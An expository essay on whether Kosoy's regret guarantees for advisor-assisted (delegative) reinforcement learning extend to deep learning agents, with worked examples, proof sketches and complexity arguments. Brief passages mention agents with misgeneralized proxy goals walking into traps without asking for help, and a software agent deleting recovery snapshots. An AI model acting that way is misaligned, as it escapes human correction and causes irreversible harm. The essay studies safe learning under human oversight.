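# Whether Regret Guarantees for Advisor-Assisted Learning Carry Over to Deep Learning Agents

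## Irreversible mistakes, advisors and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by acting. Each action changes the agent's situation and earns a numerical score, and over many repetitions the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect higher scores. Nearly all of the mathematical theory assumes that no single mistake is catastrophic, which is reasonable for a board game but not for surgery. In a small body of work that drops this assumption, the agent can hand some of its decisions to an advisor, which is a human or another system that knows the environment better. Under strict conditions, such an agent provably performs well and needs the advisor less and less. It is far from obvious that agents built on neural networks meet any of these conditions.

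### States, rewards and regret

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a surgical robot, the state would include the patient's condition and the position of the instruments, the actions would be movements, and the reward would score the patient's health at that moment. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a broad sense, a learning algorithm is also a policy, one that chooses actions based on everything that has happened so far.

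Some authors add up rewards over a fixed number of steps, $T$. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, instead lets the agent run for ever and gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent's utility is

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n R(x_n),$$

where $x_n$ is the state at step $n$ and $R$ the reward. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only keeps the total between 0 and 1. The weights $\gamma^n$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent in effect plans over about that many steps: 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, and 1,000 for $\gamma = 0.999$. This number is the effective horizon, and letting $\gamma$ approach 1 plays the same role as letting $T$ grow.

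Regret is the expected reward of a reference policy minus that of the agent. Both start from the same state, and each then continues from the states its own actions lead to. Kosoy's reference is the best possible policy; other authors use the advisor's policy, which may be worse. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of steps. An agent whose total regret after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{T}$ has lost 10 units after 100 steps and 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per step has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001. An agent that keeps losing 0.1 per step has linear regret and has not learned. In the discounted version, sublinear regret means that the shortfall in $U$ goes to 0 as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

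A trap is a situation that permanently lowers the reward the agent can still obtain. Kosoy defines a state's long-run value as the limit of the best utility obtainable from it as $\gamma$ goes to 1. An action leads into a trap if it lowers that value on average. If the surgical robot wastes 50 steps, it loses at most about $50(1-\gamma)$, which goes to zero as the horizon grows. But if it severs an artery and the patient dies, it loses a fixed share of the obtainable utility, however long the horizon.

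### Two worlds that look alike

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent starts in a state with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and action $b$ leads to Hell, where it is always 0. The agent can't leave either state. If it goes to Hell while the reference policy goes to Heaven, its regret over $T$ steps is $T-1$, because it loses one unit of reward at every step but the first.

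In a second world, the outcomes are swapped, so $b$ leads to Heaven and $a$ to Hell. The agent observes nothing before its first move that distinguishes the two worlds, so any algorithm picks $a$ with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected regret is $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the first world and $p(T-1)$ in the second. These add up to $T-1$, so in at least one of the worlds the regret is at least $(T-1)/2$, which is linear in $T$. Learning afterwards cannot reduce this regret, because the agent has no decisions left after its first move.

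Caution does not avoid the problem either. If the agent can also choose to wait, and receives a reward of ½ for every step spent in the starting state, then waiting until step $k$ and guessing gives a regret of $(k-1)/2$ if the guess is right and $T-(k+1)/2$ if it is wrong. These two regrets again add up to exactly $T-1$. An agent that always waits has a regret of $(T-1)/2$ in both worlds.

An agent that starts out 99% confident that it is in the first world will take $a$. It does well if it is right, but in the second world its regret is the full $T-1$. Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), gives the general condition. If an action triggers a trap in some worlds but is necessary for high reward in others, and no observation can distinguish those worlds beforehand, then no learner can guarantee to do well in all of them, so what an agent can guarantee depends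 on what it knows at the start.

### Resets and second chances

The problem is hard only because the effects of the agent's choice are permanent. If both actions gave a reward and returned the agent to the starting state, it could try one and learn from the reward which world it was in, losing at most one unit of reward. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning depend on an assumption that makes a similar recovery possible.

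One such assumption is that learning is episodic, with the agent returning to the starting state after every $H$ steps, say. In the two worlds above, it then loses at most one episode, or $H-1$ units, however many episodes follow. Kosoy also describes a version without a physical reset, which compares the agent in each episode with a policy that copies the agent's behaviour in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. If the agent entered a trap in an earlier episode, the comparison policy is in the trap too, so the agent can have sublinear regret while remaining trapped.

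The alternative is to assume that every error is recoverable. In a "communicating" Markov decision process, the agent can get from any state to any other, so a bad move loses at most the reward missed while getting back. A less visible form of the same assumption is to evaluate the reference policy on the states the agent reached, rather than on those the reference policy would have reached by itself. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an agent in Hell counts as a success because all actions there are equally good.

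Under assumptions like these, exploration loses little reward, so algorithms explore freely. Kosoy observes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of worlds eventually enter every trap they encounter. Her version of the two-action example shows why. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while $b$ sends it to a state that gives 0 forever, so the agent faces the same choice at every step until it takes $b$. Suppose the agent already prefers $a$ but picks an action at random on 1% of its steps, a common way to keep exploring. At each step it has a 1 in 200 chance of taking $b$, so its chance of still being out of the trap after 1,000 steps is $0.995^{1000}$, or less than 1%.

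None of this suits surgery. A hospital could treat each operation as an episode and the mathematics would still hold, but patients would die while the algorithm gathered data. An operator can reverse some mistakes by a deployed software agent, a program that operates a company's computers on its own, because a disk can often be restored from a snapshot. But restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent email, a payment to a stranger or a leaked password, and an agent with enough access can also delete the snapshots.

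An agent could make its mistakes in a simulator and act in the world only once it has finished learning, but Kosoy rejects this approach for tasks where the simulation misses some of the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet novel situations outside the laboratory, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings. This argument is stronger for agents with broader tasks, such as an assistant with internet access, which leaves the simulator as soon as it is deployed. A chess program needs no advisor because it never leaves its simulator.

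Engineers can also build the missing knowledge into the agent before it starts. Some theoretical work does this by giving the agent the exact safety constraint or a policy that is certain to be safe. This works well when somebody can write the constraint down. Kosoy looks for another approach because human knowledge is often complex, hard to formalise and partly intuitive, so it may be easier to keep a human available than to turn what the human knows into a specification.

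### Handing over the decision

So the agent gets one more action, delegation. When it delegates, the advisor chooses the action for that step, and the agent observes both the choice and the result. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a single delegation to an advisor who knows the world is enough, because the advisor takes the action that leads to Heaven and the agent's regret is zero. In Kosoy's version, where the choice recurs, the agent can keep taking $a$ by itself after seeing the advisor take it, and never has to find out what $b$ does. Delegation gives the agent evidence that an action is safe before the agent has risked it, which trial and error cannot do.

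All of this depends on the advisor knowing something the agent does not. An advisor who tosses a coin leaves the agent with an expected regret of $(T-1)/2$, as before. Kosoy acknowledged in the 2017 post that her theorem's conditions require an advisor who in some sense knows the true environment, which she called unrealistic.

The agent must now keep both its regret and its number of queries small. An agent that delegates at every step does exactly as well as its advisor but never becomes useful without it, so the theorems also require queries to become rare over time. In Kosoy's setting, constant delegation can also earn poor rewards, because the advisor must avoid traps but needs only some small minimum probability of taking the best action. If every action is safe, an advisor that acts at random meets these conditions, and an agent that always follows it does no better than acting at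 random.

In a world with traps, a sublinear regret bound is also a safety result. Suppose that a trap lowers the agent's reward by $c$ per step relative to the best policy, and that the agent enters it during the first half of a $T$-step run with probability $q$. The agent's expected regret is then at least $qcT/2$, which can grow sublinearly only if $q$ goes to 0 as $T$ grows. The protection is weaker near the end of the run, because a trap entered with only $\sqrt{T}$ steps left adds at most $c\sqrt{T}$ regret, which a sublinear bound can permit. Regret also excludes any harm that the reward does not capture.

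### Where the idea comes from

The setting is much older than the theorems about it. Clouse's 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, combined learning from a teacher with learning from reward. Kosoy cites it as a 1997 technical report and credits it with the name "ask for help". When she took up the setting in 2017, she found few theoretical results in the literature. Her *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave one, for an agent that knows neither its environment nor its reward function and an advisor that knows both. In further posts that autumn, she covered a "merely sane" advisor, catastrophes, and why the approach fails for arbitrary environments. The 2019 paper, written for a workshop on safe machine learning, gave an explicit regret bound for a finite list of possible worlds. The Machine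 Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, acknowledged in its announcement, *New paper* (2019), that the models still made many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but said Kosoy thought they already captured some of the most essential features of the problem.

Plaut and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, then tried to do without the list of worlds. In their 2024 paper, they assumed instead that what the advisor does in one state is nearly as good in a similar state, and they aimed only to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, extended the result to ordinary reward in worlds with infinitely many states. They too acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

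### What changes with a neural network

Kosoy's learner has a complete list of the ways the world might work, with a probability for each. Its caution comes from that list. In the two-world example, the agent does not take $a$ by itself as long as it cannot rule out the world in which $a$ is a trap. The learner of Plaut and colleagues has no such list, but it can measure exactly how far the present state is from earlier states where it asked the advisor, and it knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's.

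A neural network agent has neither. It is a function with a very large number of parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs score well on the training tasks. Given the starting state, it might assign action $a$ a probability of 0.97. That number reflects which outputs scored well in training, not a check that $a$ is harmless in each possible world. If training took place mostly in the first world, the network may well produce the same 0.97 in the second.

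Reinforcement-learning agents often do well in training but struggle when conditions change in deployment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) worry most about an agent that has learned a proxy goal, which coincides with the true goal during training but diverges from it afterwards. Such an agent could walk into a trap without hesitating, so it would not ask for help if it asks only when hesitant.

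The timing of learning also differs. The learners in the proofs keep learning for as long as they act, and the guarantees describe what happens as the horizon grows without limit. Developers commonly train a network first and then deploy it with its parameters fixed. A language-model agent, a large language model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a browser, can use an advisor's answer while the answer remains in the text it is processing, but the answer may not change its behavior after that.

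The impossibility argument still applies despite these differences. It assumes only that the two worlds look the same before the first move, and nothing about how the learner works, so it covers a neural network with billions of parameters as well as a lookup table. The positive result holds for learners that satisfy its premises, but it implies neither success nor failure for other agents. Does any part of the guarantee still hold for deep learning agents?

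## How the delegating learner works and what its theorem says

The agent in Kosoy's 2019 algorithm starts with $N$ hypotheses, all equally probable. Each hypothesis specifies how likely each next state is after each action, and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. For the surgical robot, one hypothesis might be that the patient's liver depends on a certain artery and that the surgeon never cuts it. All the hypotheses share their states, actions, starting state and rewards, so the agent knows what counts as success and is uncertain only about how the world and the advisor behave.

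The agent assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so it can judge whether an action is safe by working out whether the advisor might take it, without predicting where the action leads. Any action that the real advisor takes with positive probability is safe, even if the agent has never seen the advisor take it.

### One interval of the algorithm

The agent divides its run into intervals of $T$ steps. (The previous section used $T$ for the length of the whole run. Here it is the length of one interval, which is much shorter.) Within an interval, it does the following:

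1. It draws one hypothesis at random, using its current probabilities, and plans for the whole interval as if that hypothesis were true. The plan is a policy that is optimal in the long run under the drawn hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it goes through every hypothesis still on the list. If there is even one under which the advisor would never take the intended action in the current state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts by itself.
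3. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior.
4. It removes every hypothesis whose probability is now below a threshold $\eta$, and rescales again.

Sometimes, before the interval ends, the agent removes the hypothesis it drew. It then takes an action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, or delegates if there is no such action.

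Step 1 comes from an existing method, posterior sampling, and Kosoy added the check in step 2 and the removals in step 4. The agent runs the check using only its own models of the advisor, so it doesn't need to ask the real advisor anything. It also doesn't need to have seen the advisor in the same state before. One observed action can rule out a hypothesis, and each hypothesis describes the advisor in all states, so what the agent learns in one state can make it confident in another.

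The removals let the agent take small risks. Without them, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate whenever the advisor would avoid the intended action under that hypothesis, until some observation ruled the hypothesis out.

### Two worlds, run by hand

In Kosoy's version of the two-world problem, the choice recurs. In World 1, action $a$ earns 1 per step and $b$ leads into the trap. In World 2, the effects are swapped. The advisor always takes the safe action, so the agent's list pairs World 1 with an advisor who always takes $a$, and World 2 with one who always takes $b$. Suppose World 1 is the real one and $\eta$ is 0.1.

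Both hypotheses start with probability 0.5. Suppose the agent draws World 2 and therefore intends to take $b$. Under World 1 the advisor never takes $b$, so the agent delegates, and the advisor takes $a$. That action had probability 1 under World 1 and 0 under World 2, so the posterior becomes 1 for World 1 and 0 for World 2, and the agent removes World 2.

The learner had drawn that hypothesis, so for the rest of the interval it looks for an action that the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and only $a$ qualifies. In all later intervals it can only draw World 1, so it takes $a$ without delegating. If it had drawn World 1 at the start, it would have intended to take $a$, delegated because of World 2, and learned the same thing. Either way, it delegates once and has zero regret.

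The example is more typical if the advisor is less helpful and there is a third action, waiting, which gives a reward of ½ and is safe in both worlds. The advisor waits on 90% of steps and takes the safe action with the higher reward on the other 10%. The agent learns nothing from seeing the advisor wait, because waiting is equally probable under both hypotheses. It keeps delegating until the advisor takes $a$ or $b$, which takes 10 delegations on average. By then it has lost ½ on each of about 9 steps, or 4.5 units in total. From then on it takes $a$ on every step, so it does much better than the advisor, who still waits 90% of the time.

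### The sane advisor

Kosoy's conditions on the advisor use two sets of actions for each state $s$. The set $\mathcal{A}^0(s)$ contains the actions that do not lower the long-run value, in other words those that do not lead into a trap. The smaller set $\mathcal{A}^\star(s)$ contains the actions that are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the last example, waiting belongs to $\mathcal{A}^0$ but not to $\mathcal{A}^\star$. Write $v(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the advisor takes action $a$ in state $s$. The advisor is $\epsilon$-sane if, in every state $s$,

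1. every action with $v(a \mid s) > 0$ is in $\mathcal{A}^0(s)$, and
2. at least one action in $\mathcal{A}^\star(s)$ has $v(a \mid s) > \epsilon$.

The advisor that waits 90% of the time is $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1. Condition 1 is much stricter than condition 2. An advisor may waste time on almost every step, but if it has a one-in-a-million chance of entering a trap in a single state, it is not $\epsilon$-sane for any $\epsilon$.

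These conditions relaxed earlier ones. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent had to infer its rewards from the advisor, the advisor had to favour good actions systematically. A "soft maximizer", which takes better actions with higher probability, was good enough. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017) let the agent observe its rewards directly. The advisor then only had to avoid traps and give some small probability to a nearly optimal action.

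The 2017 theorem already showed that regret shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ for a fixed list of hypotheses, but it left the effect of everything else in an unspecified constant. A later post, *More precise regret bound for DRL* (DRL stands for delegative reinforcement learning), gives the bound's dependence on the number of hypotheses, on $\epsilon$ and on how quickly each world settles under its optimal policy. The 2019 paper presents essentially this bound.

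According to MIRI, the 2017 post covered "corruption", meaning states in which the reward or the advice has been tampered with, but Kosoy left this out of the paper for lack of space. Under certain assumptions, the agent avoids these states the same way it avoids traps. The paper also omits a variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone.

### The theorem

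Let $\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma)$ be the agent's regret when hypothesis $k$ is true, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Kosoy uses for utility. Suppose that the list has at least two hypotheses, that the advisor is $\epsilon$-sane under each of them, and that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 for the actions in $\mathcal{A}^\star$ to be optimal. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma) \le C\left(\eta N + \frac{\bar{t}}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{w\ln N}{\eta}} + \frac{B\,w\ln N}{\eta^2}\right).$$

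The left side is the regret averaged over the hypotheses. On the right, $C$ is a constant that is the same for all problems, and the designer chooses the threshold $\eta$ and the interval length $T$. The quantity $w=(1-\gamma)T$ is roughly the largest share of the total utility that a single interval can carry. The quantity $B$ is $1/\epsilon+|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so $B$ is large if the advisor rarely takes an optimal action or if there are many actions.

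The remaining symbol, $\bar{t}$, measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do. For a single world, $t$ is the fastest rate at which the value of any state changes with the discount factor, for discount factors between $\gamma$ and 1. Kosoy interprets this to mean that a mistake that doesn't lead into a trap loses at most about $(1-\gamma)\,t$ of utility. If the worst such mistake wastes 50 steps, $t$ is around 50. $\bar{t}$ is the average of $t$ over all hypotheses on the list.

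A second inequality limits the number of delegations $D$ over the agent's entire, infinite run. For every number $K$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\Pr\nolimits_k[D > K] \le C\left(\eta N + \frac{B\ln N}{K\eta}\right),$$

where $\Pr_k$ is the probability when hypothesis $k$ is true.

### Why the delegations run out

The proof bounds the expected number of delegations by tracking how they reduce the agent's uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of hypothesis $k$. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and $\ln N$ when all $N$ hypotheses are equally probable, as they are at the start. Even for a million hypotheses, $\ln N$ is only 13.8. A single observation can raise the entropy, but on average observations lower it. So if each delegation lowers it by at least some fixed amount on average, the expected number of delegations is at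 most $\ln N$ divided by that amount.

There is such a minimum because the agent delegates only when its hypotheses differ on whether the advisor might take a particular action, and it then sees what the advisor does. Suppose the agent intends to take action $a$ because it is optimal under the hypothesis it drew. When an optimal policy has several actions to choose from, the algorithm picks one that the advisor takes with probability above $\epsilon$ under that hypothesis. The agent delegates only if there is another hypothesis on the list under which the advisor never takes $a$. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least $\eta$, because otherwise the agent would have removed them.

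The agent may also delegate after removing the hypothesis it drew. It does this only when, for every action, there is a remaining hypothesis under which the advisor would never take that action. The advisor's action therefore rules out at least one hypothesis that had a probability of $\eta$ or more.

In both cases, Kosoy shows that a delegation lowers the entropy on average by at least

$$\eta \ln\left(1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{1/\epsilon-1}\right),$$

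which is about $0.37\,\eta\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order $\ln N/(\eta\epsilon)$.

In the example with the waiting advisor, the agent starts with an entropy budget of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Each delegation has a 10% chance of settling the question completely, so it removes 0.069 on average, and dividing 0.69 by 0.069 gives the 10 delegations found above. Kosoy's general minimum, with $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.1, is only 0.0038 per delegation, which would allow about 180. The general figure is much looser because it must cover lists where nearly all hypotheses agree about the advisor and only one, with probability $\eta$, differs.

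### Where the regret comes from

Each of the four terms in the regret bound is the price of something the agent does.

The term with $\eta^2$ bounds the utility lost through delegation, since a delegated step may earn less than the best action. The bound is loose because it treats an interval's entire utility as lost if the interval contains a delegation. Each interval accounts for at most a share $w$ of the total utility, so the loss is at most $w$ times the number of delegations. The second factor of $1/\eta$ appears because the proof compares the agent with a version of itself that drew the true hypothesis for the interval, and the agent's probability of drawing it may be as low as $\eta$.

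The square root accounts for the regret from acting on a wrong hypothesis. When the agent draws a hypothesis and follows its policy for an interval without delegating, it is safe but may receive too little reward. If it can expect less reward than it would get by following the true hypothesis, the rewards it receives provide information about which hypothesis is true. Kosoy makes this precise by adapting Russo and Van Roy's analysis of posterior sampling to show that the information gained in an interval is at least $2\eta$ times the square of the expected shortfall. This information also counts toward the limit of $\ln N$, so the shortfalls can't continue indefinitely.

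The agent may also end an interval in a worse position than the best policy would have reached. All actions so far were safe, whether the agent or the advisor took them, so the agent can still recover, and the loss is of order $t(1-\gamma)$. About $1/w$ intervals pass before discounting makes the rest negligible. Multiplying the loss per interval by the number of intervals gives the term $\bar{t}/T$. This calculation would be wrong if a trap were possible, because the loss from a trap is a fixed share of utility instead of $t(1-\gamma)$.

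The remaining term, $\eta N$, accounts for the possibility that the agent removes the true hypothesis from its list. Since the posterior is exact, a hypothesis with a probability below $\eta$ is true less than a fraction $\eta$ of the time. The agent can remove hypotheses on at most $N-1$ occasions, so its chance of ever removing the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$. If that happens, the check in step 2 no longer protects the agent, and it may enter a trap.

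To keep this possibility separate from the rest of the argument, Kosoy first analyses an imaginary setting in which a signal reveals the true hypothesis whenever the agent is about to remove it. In that setting the agent never enters a trap, and its only losses are the other three. The real run differs from the imaginary one only if the agent removes the true hypothesis. The theorem therefore still allows some chance of disaster, which the designer can reduce by lowering $\eta$, though the agent then delegates more often.

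### The bound for long horizons

A lower $\eta$ protects the true hypothesis but makes the agent ask more often and learn less each time. A longer interval reduces the number of times the agent changes plans but keeps it on a wrong plan for longer. Kosoy balances these effects by letting $\eta$ shrink in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. All four terms then shrink at the same rate. In the last one, for instance, the powers of $(1-\gamma)$ are $\tfrac34$ from $w$ and $-\tfrac12$ from $1/\eta^2$, which leaves $\tfrac14$. The resulting corollary is that for every hypothesis $k$,

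$$\mathrm{Reg}_k(\gamma) < C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}, \qquad \Xi = \left(B\,(\bar{t}+1)\,N^6\ln N\right)^{1/4},$$

and for every $K$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_k[D>K] \le C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4} + \frac{C}{K}\,N^{3/2}\,(B\ln N)^{3/4}\,(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}.$$

The corollary's bound holds for each hypothesis separately, rather than only on average as in the theorem. It is $N$ times larger than the theorem's bound because a single hypothesis could account for the entire sum. The corollary also requires $1-\gamma$ to be at most $(\bar{t}+1)^3/(N^2\ln N)$ times the smaller of $\epsilon$ and $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, so that the formula for the interval length gives at least one step.

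For an effective horizon $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the share of utility lost is of order $h^{-1/4}$. The total regret, without normalisation, is of order $h^{3/4}$, which is sublinear. The number of delegations is of order $h^{1/4}$, unless the agent drops the true hypothesis, which has a small probability. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the lost share falls by a factor of 10, while the number of delegations rises by a factor of 10. The agent delegates more in total because it keeps improbable hypotheses on its list for longer, but it delegates 1,000 times less often relative to the horizon. These rates leave out the constant $\Xi$, which contains powers of $N$ and can be very large.

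An agent that always delegates would not satisfy this bound. With the advisor who waits on 90% of steps, its average reward would be 0.55 per step, compared with 1 for the best policy. Its normalised regret would therefore be 0.45 whatever the discount factor, while the corollary's bound goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Always delegating to the random advisor also fails in a world where every action is safe, unless all actions give the same reward. That advisor is sane for any $\epsilon$ below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, but an agent that copies it loses a constant share of the utility forever.

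So the theorem guarantees more than good imitation. Plaut and colleagues (2025) point to this as a difference from their own result, which also allows a suboptimal advisor but guarantees only that the agent comes close to that advisor's performance. They also write that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the theorem as printed has no such factor. It requires finitely many states, and their number can affect the bound only indirectly, for example if recoverable mistakes take longer to undo in a world with more states.

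### The assumptions and where the proof uses them

Plaut and colleagues (2024) name two requirements for any agent that uses Bayesian inference to decide when to ask for help. The agent's hypotheses must include the true world or an approximation of it, and the agent must be able to compute or approximate the posterior. A finite list of worlds can meet both requirements, but Plaut and colleagues consider such a list unrealistic in many real situations. Kosoy's proof needs these two assumptions and several others.

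Without the restriction to finitely many states, an advisor who makes only small mistakes may not be enough. For example, a world could count how often the agent takes $a$ and how often it takes $b$, and give no reward until the agent takes a third action, $c$. If the agent takes $c$ at step $n$, it receives rewards during the next $n$ steps at a rate equal to the fraction of $a$ among its earlier actions, and nothing after that. A second world could be the same except that the rate equals the fraction of $b$.

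Suppose the advisor in both worlds tosses a coin to choose between $a$ and $b$ until it is time to take $c$. Each wrong toss loses only about one step's reward, so this advisor is sane in spirit. But the agent sees the same advice and the same zero rewards in both worlds until someone takes $c$, and then it is too late to change the count. The fractions of $a$ and $b$ add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the worlds the agent gets no more than about half the reward it could have had. A world with finitely many states cannot keep such an unbounded count.

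The proof uses its assumptions at the following points:

- The list of hypotheses is finite. The initial entropy is then $\ln N$, which limits the delegations, and the agent can remove hypotheses at most $N-1$ times, which limits its chance of removing the true one.
- The truth is on the list, and this means the true world together with the true advisor. The check in step 2 protects the agent only as long as that pair remains. If the advisor does something that has probability zero under every remaining hypothesis, the rescaling in step 3 divides by zero. Kosoy allows the agent to behave arbitrarily in that case, since the proof needs nothing from it there.
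- The advisor is $\epsilon$-sane under every hypothesis. Condition 1 is what allows the agent to conclude that an action is safe because the advisor might take it. Condition 2 makes delegations informative, and it ensures that an optimal action can pass the check once the agent has ruled out enough hypotheses.
- The advisor's choice depends only on the current state, by a rule that never changes. Step 3 relies on this when it uses advice from one moment to predict the advisor at another.
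- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent always observes the state it is in. This guarantees that long-run values exist, that some policy is optimal for all discount factors near 1, and that the cost $t$ of a recoverable mistake is finite.
- The agent computes its posterior and its plans exactly. Step 1 needs an optimal policy for every hypothesis it may draw. The limit on the chance of removing the truth holds only if a hypothesis with a posterior of 1% really is true 1% of the time.
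- The designer knows the discount factor and fixes $\eta$ and $T$ before the agent starts. If the agent keeps the same $\eta$ while the horizon grows, the term $\eta N$ stays where it is, and the bound no longer goes to zero.

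## Finite lists of world models, neural networks and the cost of computation

Kosoy's corollary contains an unspecified constant $C$, so it gives no definite number for any particular agent. Setting $C$ to 1 is arbitrary, but it shows how large everything else in the formula gets. Take ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who takes an optimal action slightly more than 10% of the time in every state. Let $\bar{t}+1$ be 10, which means that a recoverable mistake wastes about nine steps. Then $B = 1/0.1 + 10 = 20$, and

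$$\Xi^4 = 20 \times 10 \times 10^6 \times \ln 10 \approx 4.6\times 10^8.$$

The regret bound $\Xi(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ falls below 0.1 only when the effective horizon exceeds $10^4\,\Xi^4$, or about $4.6\times10^{12}$ steps. At one decision per second, that is 146,000 years. For horizons under $4.6\times10^8$ steps, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, since normalised regret can't exceed 1. At a horizon of $4.6\times10^{12}$ steps, the corollary gives a probability of at least 80% that the agent delegates no more than about 8 million times, or once in 560,000 steps.

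These are upper bounds, and a real run may go much better. In the earlier example with two worlds and an advisor who mostly waits, ten delegations were enough on average. But only the bound is guaranteed, and it gets worse quickly as the list grows. Going from 10 hypotheses to 20 multiplies the required horizon by $2^6 \times \ln 20/\ln 10$, or about 83.

### Why a longer list costs so much

The required horizon grows as $N^6 \ln N$. Only the logarithm comes from the amount the agent has to learn. The sixth power comes from the threshold $\eta$, below which the agent discards a hypothesis, and from requiring the bound to hold in every world on the list.

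If the designer wants an average regret of at most $r$, the term $\eta N$ means that $\eta$ can be at most $r/N$. The last term of the theorem has $\eta^2$ in its denominator, so it grows by a factor of $N^2$, and only a longer horizon can offset this. For the average over the list, the horizon is therefore proportional to $N^2\ln N$, which gives $4.6\times10^8$ steps in the example. Covering each hypothesis separately, as the corollary does, requires the average to be $N$ times smaller. Since regret falls only with the fourth root of the horizon, this multiplies the horizon by another factor of $N^4$.

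Some of this is probably an artefact of the proof, but not all of it. Imagine a corridor with $N-1$ doors. Under one hypothesis every door is safe, and under each of the others exactly one door is fatal. Opening a safe door earns a reward, and the advisor opens every safe door and walks past a fatal one. If all the doors are safe, the agent has to delegate at every one, because one remaining hypothesis says that door is fatal. Each delegation rules out only that hypothesis. With $n$ hypotheses left, this lowers the entropy from $\ln n$ to $\ln(n-1)$, or by roughly $1/n$, so the initial entropy of $\ln N$ runs out only after $N-1$ delegations. A cleverer learner couldn't delegate less without skipping doors, since finding one door safe doesn't show whether the next one is.

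A very small neural network with 1,000 parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000}$ possible parameter settings. If each setting is a hypothesis, $\ln N$ is about 11,000, which is manageable, but $N^6$ has nearly 29,000 digits. Many settings compute the same function, for example because swapping two hidden units changes nothing, but counting equivalent settings only once hardly helps. If the network has 100 interchangeable units, there are about $10^{158}$ ways to reorder them, against $10^{4816}$ settings.

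A bound that grew only with $\ln N$ could be useful for a neural network. For a billion parameters, $\ln N$ is about $1.1\times10^{10}$, well below the trillions of words on which developers train large language models. Whether the guarantee is useful for networks therefore depends almost entirely on whether the power of $N$ can be replaced by something closer to $\ln N$.

### Measures of complexity for networks

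For ordinary prediction, learning theory has this kind of replacement. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a researcher's essay on open problems in reinforcement learning theory, explains that the number of examples a learner needs typically grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and that another measure replaces the logarithm when the class is infinite. Three such measures matter here, and the corridor shows how much they can differ.

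The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the corridor it is 1, because any one door may be safe or fatal but no hypothesis makes two doors fatal. The VC dimension indicates how many examples a learner needs when the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

The Littlestone dimension does not assume a fixed distribution. An adversary picks the inputs one at a time, and the learner guesses each answer before seeing it. The dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner. In the corridor it is again 1, because the learner can guess "safe" every time and knows everything after its first mistake. That mistake is fatal in the corridor, although making only one would be an excellent result for a spam filter.

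The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each one is still undecided after correct answers to all the earlier ones, meaning that two functions in the class agree on the earlier inputs (up to a tolerance, if their values are real numbers) but differ on the new one. In the corridor it is $N-1$, the same as the number of delegations. An agent that must never make a mistake has to ask whenever the answer is still undecided, so the eluder dimension is usually the relevant dimension for it.

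Deep networks have a finite VC dimension, which grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of layers. Unfortunately, their Littlestone dimension is infinite if a network can place a threshold anywhere on a real-valued input, although finite precision limits it to the number of bits that store the parameters. The eluder dimension can be enormous even for a single neuron. A neuron with output $\max(0, w\cdot x-b)$, where $x$ is an input of length 1, can be active in one small region around the direction $w$ and output zero everywhere else. If $x$ has 1,000 coordinates, more than $10^{60}$ such regions with a radius of 30 degrees fit without overlapping. A different neuron can be active in each region, so the class of all such neurons has an eluder dimension of more than $10^{60}$.

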